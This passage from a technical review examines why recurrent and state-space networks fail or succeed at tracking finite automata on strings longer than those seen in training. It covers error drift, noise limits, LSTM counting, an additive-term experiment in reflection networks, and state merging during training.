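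The individual numbers for affine networks are rough. Chung and colleagues largely followed the training procedure of Shakerinava and colleagues, who obtained a passing length of 940 for one-layer AUSSM on C6, compared with 200 in the table. For one-layer Simple AUSSM on C2, Chung and colleagues report an average of 500 over seeds but a best result of 300, which cannot both be right. The difference between affine and state-dependent networks is much larger than these discrepancies, and it also appeared on two other groups, with 8 and 12 elements.

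A state-dependent recurrence can correct state errors, but training may not find a way to do so. In experiments by Shakerinava and colleagues, an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network reached length 1,000 on six groups but failed to extrapolate on three others, including addition modulo 60 and a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects.

### Failures with other causes

Chung and colleagues conclude that affine trackers fail when accumulated error overtakes the separation between states, "not when expressivity runs out", but some of the networks in the table do fail for lack of expressivity. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that a one-layer affine network with a separate multiplier for each state value, even if the multipliers are complex numbers, can track a group at finite precision only if the order of the operations does not matter. The order matters in S3, so one-layer Negative Mamba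 and Simple AUSSM have no exact S3 solution to drift from.

The theorem implies that the one-layer Linear RNN cannot represent parity. The network applies the same matrix for every symbol. Since a 0 must leave both parities unchanged, this matrix has to act as the identity on the direction between the even and odd states. A 1 can then only add a constant, and the same constant cannot move the even state to the odd one and the odd state to the even one.

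This weakens the evidence from another experiment, in which Chung and colleagues kept the form of the Linear RNN and varied only the function applied after each update. On S3, tanh and four other nonlinear functions all reached 1,000, while the affine version, which applied no function, failed. But the affine version had no exact solution to learn. Two other functions, which rescale the whole vector, also failed, and their failure is more informative because they are nonlinear. Chung and colleagues suggest that such functions treat the separating directions almost alike and so cannot shrink errors selectively, but they call this an intuition, not a proof.

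Training can also fail to find an exact solution that the network is able to represent. Two layers of rotations can track S3 exactly, but the two-layer AUSSM networks that Shakerinava and colleagues trained did not learn to extrapolate on it. When the researchers started training close to the exact solution, the network learned the task and worked on strings at least four times as long as those in training.

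Gated DeltaProduct is the clearest example of an affine network that has the necessary operations but still fails on long strings. The operations in S3 correspond to reflections and rotations of a triangle, and two reflections make a rotation, so a single layer can approximate an exact solution as closely as desired. The longest length at which the network passed on S3 was 400.

### Injected errors and growing spread

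Chung and colleagues tested error correction directly by running one-layer networks twice on each of 200 random S3 strings. In the second run, they added a small random error to the hidden state at step 20, then compared the two runs symbol by symbol. By step 1,000, the median error had shrunk to about 0.000005 of its original size in the tanh RNN and about 0.00004 in the State-gated RNN.

Some of the affine networks also reduced the error, but much less. It fell to 26% in Mamba by step 60 and to 47% in Negative Mamba by step 100. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the factors in these networks, which shrink the hidden state whether a difference is an error or separates two automaton states.

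The Token-gated RNN instead amplified the injected error, multiplying it by about 400 billion by step 500, or roughly 5.7% per step. It could still track S3 up to its passing length of 500 because the separation between states grew along with the errors. The absolute size of an error is therefore a poor guide to whether the network's state is still readable.

The ratio q(t) is more informative. In the tanh and State-gated RNNs, it stayed below 0.5 throughout runs of 1,500 symbols. In one-layer Mamba and Mamba-3, which had not learned S3, it was above 0.5 almost from the start. In Negative Mamba and the Token-gated RNN, it started below 0.5 and rose above it before the models reached their passing lengths. In both, most of the spread initially lay outside the separating directions, where it does little harm, but the part inside them became larger near the passing length.

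Across 107 training runs on S3, the crossing time predicted the passing length well, with a correlation of 0.87 between their logarithms, but the networks kept passing after the crossing. The median q at the passing length was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.08), so failure came nearer to q = 1 than to q = 0.5. This is likely because an error of half the separation causes a wrong answer only if it points directly at the nearest competing state, and most errors in a high-dimensional space point elsewhere. With a separation of 2 and a drift of 0.01 per step, failure at q = 1 would come after 200 steps instead of 100.

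The correlation stays between 0.87 and 0.90 when the threshold is raised from 0.5 to as high as 4, but falls to 0.32 when it is lowered to 0.25. However, q(t) uses the network's own readout weights, so it measures something close to accuracy. A high correlation therefore shows that q describes the failure well, but is weaker evidence that steady drift caused it. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recover the drift term from a trained network, so they test the consequences of the formula for T without putting a separately measured drift into it.

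### Why parity is a weak test

Several affine networks reached 1,000 on C2 but failed much earlier on C6 and S3. C2 is parity, which has only two states, and these can lie far apart. Its one non-trivial operation swaps the states when the network reads a 1. An exact affine tracker does this by reflecting the hidden state through the midpoint between them, which turns an error δ into −δ. The next 1 turns it back into δ. The network never removes the error, but its answers remain correct as long as the error is smaller than the distance from either state to the midpoint.

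New errors can cancel in the same way. In the tracker with a drift of 0.01, when two 1s occur in a row, the first maps h to −h + 0.01 and the second maps that back to h, so the two errors cancel. On a random string, the 1s keep reversing the sign of the accumulated error, so the error behaves like a random walk. Its typical size after n symbols is 0.01√n, or about 0.32 after 1,000 symbols, while a wrong answer requires an error of 1.

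This tracker would classify more than 99% of random strings of length 1,000 correctly, although its horizon is 100. It fails only on unusual strings, such as a 1 followed by a hundred 0s, which a random test will almost never include. A network can therefore pass a random parity test at length 1,000 without any error correction.

### Which regular languages the theorem covers

Chung and colleagues used only groups and suggest bracket matching and code execution as next steps, but the theorem applies to any automaton with a non-empty string that leaves every state unchanged. Such a string exists exactly when some symbol permutes the states. If a symbol merges two states, no later symbol can separate them, so a string that leaves every state unchanged can contain only permuting symbols. Conversely, repeating a permuting symbol enough times returns every state to itself.

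Of the seven Tomita grammars, only 1, 5 and 6 meet this condition. In grammar 1, the symbol 1 leaves both states unchanged, and in grammars 5 and 6 both symbols permute the states. Grammar 4, for example, does not meet it. This grammar forbids three 0s in a row, so its automaton counts consecutive 0s. A 1 resets the count, which sends three different states to the start state. A 0 sends both the state for two 0s and the dead state to the dead state. The theorem does not apply to grammar 4 because neither symbol permutes the states.

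An affine network can discard errors by resetting a value in its state. Multiplying the value by 0 erases it along with any error in it, and the network can then write a new value. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that networks like Mamba, whose multipliers are never negative, can model a regular language at finite precision and for strings of any length if and only if the language is star-free. A star-free language is a regular language that can be recognized without counting modulo a number. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) lists Tomita grammars 1, 2, 4 and 7 as star-free and 3, 5 and 6 as not. An affine network can therefore, in principle, be correct at every length on the four star-free grammars.

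Some errors in grammar 4 survive resets, however, because the network must also remember whether three 0s in a row have ever occurred. A 1 leaves both the start state and the dead state unchanged, and the subtraction in the proof requires only two such states. In an exact one-layer affine network, an error along the line between them therefore persists through any number of 1s. Sarrof and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying stored values by exactly 1, which adds no error. A trained network with a multiplier of 0.999 would slowly lose its record of the three 0s.

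### Noise that no recurrence can correct

State-dependent recurrences can correct errors, but only up to a certain size. Casey's theorem does not cover Gaussian noise, which occasionally produces an error large enough to move the hidden state into the wrong basin, even if the noise is typically small. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* (journal version 1999), Maass and Sontag worked out which regular languages a network can still recognize when such noise enters at every step.

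The answer is a very small class. A language L over an alphabet U survives exactly when

L = E₁ ∪ U\*E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are finite sets of strings and U\* is the set of all strings. A string belongs to L if it is on the finite list E₁ or ends with one of the strings in E₂. "Ends with 0" is such a language, but "begins with 0" is not, although its automaton needs to remember only the first symbol.

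The proof shows that noise steadily reduces the influence of earlier hidden states. The hidden values lie in a bounded region, and Gaussian noise can move the network from any point in it to any other. So, for some constant c > 0, the next hidden state at each step comes from one fixed distribution with probability at least c, regardless of the current hidden state. If two copies of the network start from different hidden states and read the same r symbols, their probabilities of acceptance differ by at most (1 − c)ʳ.

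To recognize a language reliably, the network must accept strings in the language with probability at least ½ + ε and all others with probability at most ½ − ε. Once (1 − c)ʳ is below 2ε, symbols before the last r cannot change the answer. If c is 0.01 and the network must be right 90% of the time, r = 23 is enough.

None of the seven Tomita grammars is in the surviving class. Grammars 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 have dead states, so an early violation must determine the answer however long the string continues, and grammars 5 and 6 require a count over the whole string. Good attractors can still delay failure for a long time. If noise switched a parity tracker to the wrong basin once in a million steps on average, the tracker would be right about 91% of the time after 100,000 symbols and 57% after a million. The theorem is therefore compatible with *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural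 Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), which reports that networks trained with noise worked on strings several orders of magnitude longer than those in training.

Maass and Sontag note that, by contrast, suitable networks can recognize every regular language when the noise is small and bounded. This is the relevant case for a network run on an ordinary computer without added noise, because the rounding error at each step is bounded as long as the hidden values are.

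## Hidden states that grow beyond the range seen in training

An affine recurrence has no built-in limit on its hidden values. In the tracker with a drift of 0.01, a run of a thousand 0s takes h from 1 to 11, whereas no string of up to 32 symbols takes it above 1.32. The tracker still answers correctly because it accepts whenever h is above 0. But when growth takes a hidden state to values that never occurred in training, the answer depends on how the readout extends beyond its training data. This is a different problem from the drift that took the same tracker from −1 to 0, which moved the hidden state towards the region of a different automaton state.

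A growing hidden value can cause errors even when the network still tracks parity correctly. A fourth tracker has two hidden values, s and g, which start at 1 and 0. A 0 leaves s unchanged, a 1 reverses its sign, and every symbol adds 0.1 to g. The network accepts a string when its score, s − 0.1g, is above 0. After n symbols g equals 0.1n, so a string of even parity scores 1 − 0.01n, which is positive up to n = 99. The network rejects every string of 100 or more symbols, although s is still exactly 1 or −1. On strings of up to 32 symbols, the term 0.1g never exceeds 0.32 and changes no answer, so training accuracy would be the same without it.

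A tanh unit cannot grow this way, because its output always lies between −1 and 1. A GRU's state stays in the same range, since each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a tanh output. Networks with bounded units can still give wrong answers, as the two-neuron networks with too few attractors did, but long strings cannot push their hidden states arbitrarily far from those seen in training.

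A leak also limits growth, though it may not keep the hidden state within the range seen in training. If h starts at 0 and every symbol maps it to 0.99h + 0.1, h never exceeds 10. After 32 symbols it is only about 2.75, so a readout trained on strings of that length has not seen most of the range that h can reach on longer strings.

### Counting cells in LSTMs

The LSTM, which dates from 1997, carries a memory cell c with no fixed bound. Its update is

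c′ = f·c + i·c̃,

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the candidate c̃ lies between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1, a candidate of 1 or −1 makes the cell count up or down. In the same year as their extraction method, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, argued that this gives LSTMs more power than GRUs and tanh networks at finite precision.

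A small LSTM and a small GRU were trained on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. This language is not regular, because each number of a's requires a different number of b's and therefore its own state. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, after which it rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one b too many. The GRU accepted an extra b from n = 39, well inside the training range. On strings of n a's, n b's and n c's, with n up to 50 in training, the LSTM was correct up to n = 100.

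The LSTM's cell grew to more than twice its training range without harm, but its count eventually became too imprecise. Weiss and colleagues explain that the gates do not fully saturate, so the steps up and down differ slightly, for instance 0.99 up and 0.98 down. With those steps, the count would be off by half a step after about 49 a's and 49 b's. If half a step is enough for a wrong answer, the trained LSTM's steps must have differed by only about 0.002 per pair of a and b.

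A counter can also imitate a regular language on short strings. For Tomita grammar 6, a cell could hold the number of 0s minus the number of 1s, and the readout would have to accept whenever this difference is a multiple of 3. A readout built from a finite number of piecewise linear units can switch between accepting and rejecting only finitely many times as the difference varies. Such a network could classify every string of the training lengths correctly, but it would misclassify some long runs of a single symbol even if it counted exactly.

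### Removing one term from a reflection network

*The Automaton Underneath*, a preprint by Howe (2026), tests what an additive term does to networks whose other operations cannot change the size of the hidden state. The update is

h′ = Rₖ ⋯ R₂R₁h + b, with b = W_b e,

where e is a vector that encodes the input symbol and W_b is a learned matrix. Each R is a Householder matrix, I − 2uuᵀ, which reflects the hidden state through the plane perpendicular to a unit vector u. The input symbol determines the vectors u. Since reflections preserve length, only b can make the hidden state larger.

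The number of reflections per symbol, k, determines which rearrangements the network can perform. Swapping two objects takes one reflection, and moving m objects around a cycle takes m − 1. *DeltaProduct*, the 2025 paper whose architecture Howe adapts, therefore states that k reflections are enough for permutations of up to k + 1 objects in one layer.

Howe trained networks with 112 hidden units to follow one object through a sequence of rearrangements, with two possible input symbols per task. S4 and S5 contain all rearrangements of four and five objects, and A5 contains the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. He trained each network on 4,000 strings of length 32, requiring an answer after every symbol. Howe then measured accuracy at each position of strings of length 512, both for the full network and for one without b. He also set W_b to zero in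 the trained full networks without retraining them.

| Task | Reflections per symbol | With b: position 32 / 512 | Without b: position 32 / 512 | W_b set to zero after training: position 512 | Seeds above 0.9 after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| Addition modulo 3 | 2 | 1.00 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.34 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 |
| S4 | 3 | 1.00 / 0.26 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 | 4 of 5 |
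| A5 | 4 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 |
| S5 | 4 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 of 5 |

*Median accuracy over five random seeds, with the smallest number of reflections that the task requires.*

With the additive term, every network in the table fitted strings of the training length, but accuracy fell to about chance by position 512. Without the term, the median network gave correct answers at 16 times the training length on every task except addition modulo 3. With too few reflections, neither version fitted even the short strings. On S5 with three reflections, for example, accuracy at position 32 was 0.28 with the term and 0.27 without it.

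The minimum number of reflections depends partly on how the task is posed. Howe notes that DeltaProduct networks extrapolated on S4 and A5 with only two reflections because the task required them to identify the whole rearrangement, which they could represent as a rotation in three dimensions. His own task used a linear readout of one object's position, which did not allow this shortcut.

### Why the automaton survives under the added term

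Zeroing W_b restored exact tracking in 18 of 20 seeds across parity, S4, A5 and S5. Those 18 networks had therefore learned the right reflections and a usable readout, even though their answers on long strings were no better than guessing before the change.

The geometry of the S5 network suggests how both can be true. Two symbols with four reflections each use at most eight vectors u. In a space of 112 dimensions, at least 104 independent directions are perpendicular to all eight, and no reflection changes the hidden state along them. Whatever b adds in those directions therefore accumulates with every symbol. On random strings, the accumulated sum will typically be about 16 times as large after 512 symbols as after 32, while the distances between the hidden states for the object's five positions stay the same.

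A linear readout adds the two parts. The accumulated part can be too small to matter on short strings but large enough on long ones to outweigh the part that tracks the object, as 0.1g outweighs s in the fourth tracker. The network would then give the same answer to almost every long string, so its accuracy would be near chance. This is only a plausible explanation of Howe's figures, because he reports that the hidden state grew but does not separate it into these directions.

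Before running the main experiments, he predicted that the networks used b to fit the short strings and that zeroing W_b would ruin their accuracy at position 32. But all 49 trained networks that fitted the short strings with the term still fitted them after he removed it.

Another set of runs began from an exact solution that Howe built by hand, with W_b at zero. Ordinary training then enlarged the additive term, and accuracy at position 512 fell from 1.00 to 0.50 on parity and 0.23 on S5. Networks that started from the same solution but had no additive term stayed at 1.00. Setting W_b back to zero after training restored accuracy to 1.00 in the networks that had the term. Training can therefore lead a network away from an exact solution even when it starts there.

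Howe argues that cross-entropy keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers that are already correct, and that a larger hidden state can produce this confidence. He says that only the additive term can raise confidence this way, since reflections cannot enlarge the hidden state. That claim is too strong, because larger readout weights would also raise confidence, without harming long strings. The experiment shows that training enlarges b, but not why the optimizer doesn't rely on the readout alone.

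The repair was much less reliable when the networks had more reflections than necessary. On parity with two or four reflections, zeroing W_b restored only one or two of five seeds. Howe suggests that the spare reflections adapt to the additive term during training and so are badly set once it is removed.

Addition modulo 3 failed even in networks built without an additive term. With four reflections, median accuracy at position 512 was 0.00, worse than guessing, although some seeds reached 1.00. Howe attributes this to a steady rotational drift. Two reflections make a rotation by twice the angle between their vectors u, and an exact solution needs a rotation of 120 degrees. If each rotation overshot by 0.12 degrees, repeating the same symbol would produce an error of under 4 degrees after 32 symbols and about 61 degrees after 512, just past halfway to the next state. The size of the hidden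 state would not change. It is still an open question why A5, which also uses rotations, did not drift in this way.

The study is a preprint by a single author, who registered his predictions in his own code repository rather than with a third party. It covers one architecture, one optimizer and five seeds for each main setting. The 202 runs took about 53 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so other researchers could check them with little computing time.

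### Additive terms in other networks

Related experiments support Howe's result for only some architectures. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks on strings of 2 to 10 symbols and tested them on much longer ones. In networks restricted to rotations, additive terms reduced accuracy on modular addition from nearly perfect to about chance. Networks with unrestricted matrices did equally well with or without these terms.

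They also froze a random recurrent network and trained only its readout on parity. Without additive terms, the network was perfect at length 400 after two training examples, but with input-dependent additive terms it was near chance. Training never changed the recurrence, so the failure cannot be due to the optimizer enlarging those terms. An additive term that is large enough can therefore do harm even without training.

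The hidden state can still grow in a network without additive terms, because a matrix can stretch it at each step. But Ebrahimi and Memisevic point out that in a purely multiplicative network, a program can fix this by rescaling the hidden state at every step. This works because multiplying the whole hidden state by 10 makes all later hidden states 10 times as large, and a linear readout without a constant term still ranks the possible answers in the same order. With an additive term, rescaling would change how much each new addition counts relative to the past.

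Other networks need the additive term. In *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models*, Terzić, Hersche and colleagues (2024) studied networks that multiply each hidden value separately by a complex number. They trained the networks on strings of up to 90 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 600. On a 60-state automaton where the order of inputs did not matter, a version with a linear readout scored 100% without the additive term and 65.8% with it. On another where order did matter, the best version without the term scored 8.35% and the best with it scored 61.0%. Separate multiplications give the same result in any order, so only the additive term could record the order.

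Hidden states can also stay bounded when the update includes an additive term. Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, use matrices with one nonzero entry per column, of magnitude below 1. If those magnitudes are at most 0.99, each step shrinks the sum of the absolute hidden values by at least 1% before adding the new input, so bounded additions cannot make the sum grow without limit. Howe cites this network's exact results on S5 as evidence against any general rule that additive terms prevent long-range tracking.

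### The unexplored-states account

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose the unexplored states hypothesis to explain why recurrent networks fail on long inputs. According to this hypothesis, a network trained for long enough on short sequences overfits to the hidden states that those sequences produce, so it performs badly on the different states that longer sequences produce.

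Their evidence comes mainly from language models, which they judged by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token of text. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the hidden values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Most of the change came from a few parts of the hidden state. Training on more text could worsen the problem. An 85-million-parameter model began to fail beyond its training length only after it had seen more than 7.5 times the text that standard scaling rules recommend for its size.

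To test the hypothesis, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu briefly continued the training of existing models but changed the hidden state at the start of each sequence, which is normally zero. They compared four methods:

- Random noise helped a 370-million-parameter model slightly and did not fix models with 780 million or 1.3 billion.
- Noise with the mean and variance of real final states helped the first two models considerably but did not fix the largest.
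- State passing, which starts from the final hidden state of an unrelated sequence, worked for all three up to 32,000 tokens.
- Truncated backpropagation through time, which splits a long sequence into chunks and carries the hidden state across them, worked about equally well.

These results came after 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training. With 500 steps, state passing extended good predictions from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The last two methods worked and crude noise failed, which fits the claim that training must include realistic hidden states. The model trained with state passing had a larger hidden state than the original at almost every position, so large values alone were not the problem. The spread of its hidden state stopped changing much after the training length.

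Low perplexity is weaker evidence for state tracking, because a language model can predict text well while forgetting everything except recent tokens, whereas parity depends on the first symbol as much as the last. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu recognized this problem and also tested tasks that depend on distant tokens. In a copying task, they trained a model from scratch on strings of 50 to 100 symbols and tested it at length 300. State passing raised the share of characters copied correctly from 27% to 47%, a substantial gain but still far from the exact memory that an automaton requires.

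### Where the two accounts disagree

Howe argues that his training runs starting from an exact solution are evidence against incomplete state coverage as the cause in his networks. At the start, the hidden state can take only a few values, and strings of 32 symbols reach all of them. The network still moves away from the solution, even though training misses none of these states.

This is good evidence that the failure can occur without poor coverage at the outset, but weaker evidence about what happens next. Once W_b is no longer zero, strings of 512 symbols produce hidden states that strings of 32 do not, and no training example penalizes wrong answers from those states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu describe this situation, and their hypothesis explains why training does not correct the result. Howe's experiment explains how the hidden states leave the familiar range in the first place.

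To test the two accounts against each other, one could start Howe's network from the exact solution, keep the additive term, and carry the hidden state across 16 chunks of 32 symbols. Neither paper reports this experiment. If accuracy at position 512 stayed at 1.00, wider coverage would be enough to prevent the damage. If it still fell to chance, the unexplored-states account would explain little about these networks.

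Training a parity tracker with state passing would require some care with the labels. In a language model, state passing can join two unrelated texts, because the model should learn to cope with an irrelevant past. But if a parity tracker's earlier string had odd parity, the labels for the next string must start from odd, or training would teach the network to forget the bit it should keep.

### Why growth defeats a finite partition

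Extraction by clustering works only if long strings produce hidden states in regions already identified from short strings. The repaired tracker meets this condition because its hidden state stays close to one of its two attractors, however long the string is.

In the fourth tracker, g grows without limit. Suppose that k-means, applied to strings of up to 32 symbols, returns four centers at (1, 0.8), (−1, 0.8), (1, 2.4) and (−1, 2.5), where the first number is s and the second is g. The small difference between the last two could come from the choice of sample strings. For a long string with even parity, the squared distance to the last center minus the squared distance to the third is

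4 + (g − 2.5)² − (g − 2.4)² = 4.49 − 0.2g.

This becomes negative once g reaches 22.5, at 225 symbols. From then on, strings of both parities fall into the last cluster, which stands for odd parity.

The same thing happens in higher dimensions. Write a long-string hidden state as a + tv, where a holds the automaton state, v is the direction of growth and t keeps increasing. The squared distance to a center c is

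‖a + tv‖² − 2a·c − 2t v·c + ‖c‖².

The first term is the same for every center, and the term with t eventually outweighs the other two. The nearest center is then the one farthest along v, whatever a is, unless centers tie exactly, which is rare when they are computed from a sample.

A fixed grid fails differently, by producing more apparent states as the test strings get longer, although the tracked parity has only two values. If each cell covers one unit of g, strings of up to 32 symbols occupy four cells for each parity, and strings of up to 512 symbols occupy 52.

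A partition based only on the sign of s, ignoring g, would track parity on strings of any length. But short strings cannot guarantee that this partition is right, because two networks can produce identical hidden states up to length 32 and respond differently to larger values of g. The partition would also misdescribe the fourth tracker, because a faithful automaton for that tracker, as for the leaky one, would have to count symbols too. For an ideal counter that matches a's with b's, no finite partition is faithful.

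Setting the additive term to zero before extraction would keep g at 0 and reduce the hidden states to two points, so extraction would recover the two-state automaton. That automaton would match the target language but would not faithfully represent the original network.

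## How training merges equivalent histories into a finite set of states

Some recurrent networks trained only on short strings still develop a finite set of hidden states that works for strings of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied this in networks learning streaming parity, the task of reporting the parity of the string so far. They trained the network on every string of up to 10 symbols, and its error also went to zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

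The network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and a linear output layer. Van Rossem and Saxe initialized it with small weights and trained it for 1,000 epochs by plain gradient descent on the squared error, without regularization. The training objective did not reward correct answers beyond length 10.

### One state for each hidden vector

Their extraction rule is simpler than clustering or query learning. They run the network on every training string and create one state for each distinct hidden vector. To find a transition, they feed the network one more symbol and look up the state of the resulting vector. Because the network is deterministic, two strings that lead to exactly the same vector produce the same outputs on every continuation.

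The automaton is finite once every transition leads to an existing state. Suppose every six-symbol string produces a vector that some shorter string also produces. Adding a seventh symbol then produces a vector that some string of at most six symbols already produces, and the same argument applies to every later symbol. Longer strings therefore produce no new hidden states, so the network never reaches the unfamiliar states to which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute failures on long inputs.

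Trained vectors are rarely identical, so van Rossem and Saxe treat two vectors as the same state when the distance between them is below 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. This weakens the argument, because a small difference can grow. The saddle in Tino's two-neuron network multiplies distances in one direction by about 2.1 per symbol, so a difference of 0.001 could reach about 0.04 after five symbols. Near an attractor, the difference would shrink instead. The extraction rule does not distinguish these cases, so the tests at length 10,000 are an essential part of the evidence.

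### From a tree to a finite automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every epoch. At first it had few states, because small random weights give many strings nearly the same hidden vector, and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree, in which each string had its own state. A tree covering all binary strings of up to 10 symbols has 2,047 states. Like a lookup table, it fits the training data but does not determine what should happen after an eleventh symbol.

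When the training loss reached about zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until the automaton was finite. The validation loss had not improved while the network was fitting the tree, but now it fell suddenly at all tested lengths at once. In a leaky parity tracker, by contrast, each small increase in the leak factor would extend the horizon by a limited number of symbols.

The mergers were not a side effect of all hidden states moving closer together. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training.

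### Why gradient descent brings hidden states together

Suppose two strings require the same answer and the network already answers correctly for one of them. Because the network's output depends continuously on its hidden vector, moving the second string's vector towards the first string's also moves the second string's answer towards the correct one. Gradient descent can reduce the loss this way.

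Van Rossem and Saxe turn this intuition into a model of two histories whose hidden vectors lie close together. In the training data, N continuations follow both histories. They ignore the details of the architecture and assume that gradient descent directly adjusts the two vectors and, for each continuation, the map from a vector to the answer. Because the vectors are close, they treat each map as linear.

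Let d be the distance between the vectors, and let S measure how strongly the answers depend on that distance, so that the average squared gap between the two histories' answers is d²S. If the histories require the same answers, training has to bring d²S to zero. Either the vectors come together, or the answers stop depending on the difference between them. The starting values decide which happens, because gradient descent in this model leaves the quantity

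A = d² − KS

unchanged. The factor K is N times the ratio of two effective learning rates, that of the hidden vectors divided by that of the output maps. When A is positive, d² cannot fall below A, so S goes to zero and the vectors stay apart. When A is negative, S cannot reach zero, so d must.

For example, let d² start at 0.04 and S at 0.01. If K is 1, A is 0.03, and the vectors end about 0.17 apart, not much closer than the initial 0.2. If K is 10, A is −0.06, and the vectors merge. Ten times as many shared continuations would be enough to make them merge.

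Histories that require different answers cannot merge. In general, the squared distance at the end of training is

A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²),

where B² is K times the average squared difference between the required answers. This is zero only if B is zero and A is not positive.

The basic model predicts that vectors with matching futures approach each other from the start, so it does not explain why a tree forms first. A second version lets the two vectors move at different speeds. A string of n symbols passes through the recurrent weights n times, so a change in those weights should move its hidden vector at a rate roughly proportional to n. The vector of a long string can therefore move faster than that of a short one, so that the distance between them grows before it shrinks. In the experiments, pairs with a larger difference in length were more likely to separate before merging. Pairs with matching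 futures that first separated and later merged accounted for the entire fall in the number of states.

### The merger condition

The condition A < 0 becomes more useful when it is written in terms of string lengths. Van Rossem and Saxe assume that, at the start of training, each symbol shrinks the distances between hidden vectors by an average factor G below 1. Smaller initial weights mean a smaller G. The initial d² is then roughly proportional to Gᵐ, where m is the length of the shorter history, and the initial S to Gⁿ, where n is the length of the shortest shared continuation. Two nearby histories merge if they require the same answer after every shared continuation and

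C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ.

C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, so the condition predicts which changes favor mergers but not how many training strings a given network needs. The condition has three consequences.

Training merges two histories only if they have the same future outputs for every continuation in the training data. This is the Myhill-Nerode criterion, limited to those continuations. Van Rossem and Saxe counted 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged, and the two states in every pair had the same future outputs.

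The restriction to the training data matters more for other languages than for parity. Two strings with the same parity have the same future, so the current answer identifies the state. In Tomita grammar 4, which forbids three 0s in a row, a string that ends in 1 and a string that ends in 00 can both be in the language, but a further 0 separates them. If both strings have the maximum training length, the only continuation they share in the data is the empty string, so the condition would permit merging them even though the grammar requires separate states.

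**The histories must be long enough.** The shortest continuation is the empty string, so n is 0 and the right-hand side is N/Gᵐ. If G is 0.1, one more symbol in each history multiplies 1/Gᵐ by 10. It also roughly halves N, because longer histories allow fewer continuations within the 10-symbol limit, so the right-hand side grows about fivefold. In the trained network, mergers appeared only once the shorter history reached a certain length. Even then, some pairs with matching futures did not merge, possibly because their vectors never came close enough for the model to apply.

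**Merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights.** More data raises N, and smaller weights lower G. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and found a sharp boundary. Networks on one side kept a tree and scored at chance, 0.5, on 30 strings of length 100, while those on the other had far fewer states and scored 1.0. All of these networks had fitted their training sets, so training performance did not show which side a network was on.

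### Other tasks and architectures

Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on regular tasks from randomly generated automata with one to seven states and found similar behavior. On parity, a tanh network and a network with a jump in its output function also gave similar results, although the jump made training noisier. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on ReLU units, and strict continuity may not be necessary. But the researchers used even smaller initial weights for the random tasks and the tanh network, so these results don't show that mergers are common under ordinary training settings.

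The evidence for Transformers is weaker. In a one-layer Transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96, the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, but the hidden layer showed no clear mergers. The count also depended heavily on the distance threshold, because much larger or smaller thresholds gave either a single state or the maximum number at every epoch.

### Redundant states and truly different states

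The final parity automaton still had far more than two states. Van Rossem and Saxe minimized it with Hopcroft's algorithm and obtained the two-state parity automaton. The extra states were redundant because they had different hidden vectors but led to the same outputs as other states for any further input.

The repaired parity tracker from earlier also has redundant states, although it involves no training. On strings of up to 10 symbols, the 1% rule gives it seven states. Five of these, across the two parities, come from strings of zero, one and two symbols, whose hidden values are far enough apart to count separately. All longer strings fall into the other two states, one near each attractor. Transitions from these two states lead back to the same two, so the automaton is finite, and minimization reduces it to the parity automaton.

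The leaky tracker yields 21 states on the same strings: one for the empty string and two for every length from 1 to 10. These states are not redundant. The strings 0 and 00 lead to hidden values of 0.98 and 0.9604, and the tracker gives the same answers after both for every continuation of up to 111 symbols. But after 112 more 0s, it accepts the first string, now 113 symbols long, and rejects the second, now 114. The smallest DFA that matches the tracker at every length has 227 states.

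Minimizing an extracted automaton can still hide such differences. The leaky tracker's 21-state automaton has no transitions from its two states for length 10, because an eleventh symbol leads to new vectors. If a program fills in the missing transitions using the nearest existing states, longer strings stay in those two states, and minimization returns the two-state parity automaton. The minimization is correct, but the filled-in automaton no longer describes the network on long strings.

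An automaton with extra states that are truly different can also match the target on short strings without being equivalent to it. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that a finite learned automaton must be equivalent to the target if the training set contains every string whose length is at most the number of states in the target. For parity, that length is two symbols. But the leaky tracker's 227-state automaton is not equivalent to parity, even though it agrees with parity on every string of up to 113 symbols. A safe test length depends on the sizes of both automata. If they have p and q states and are not equivalent, Moore's argument applied to all p + q states shows that they must disagree on some string of at most p + q − 2 symbols. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* makes the related point that if a learner has spare states, longer training inputs may be needed to determine its rule.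 Van Rossem and Saxe's parity result does not depend on their general claim, because they minimized the extracted automaton and compared it directly with the target.

### Extraction before the mergers finish

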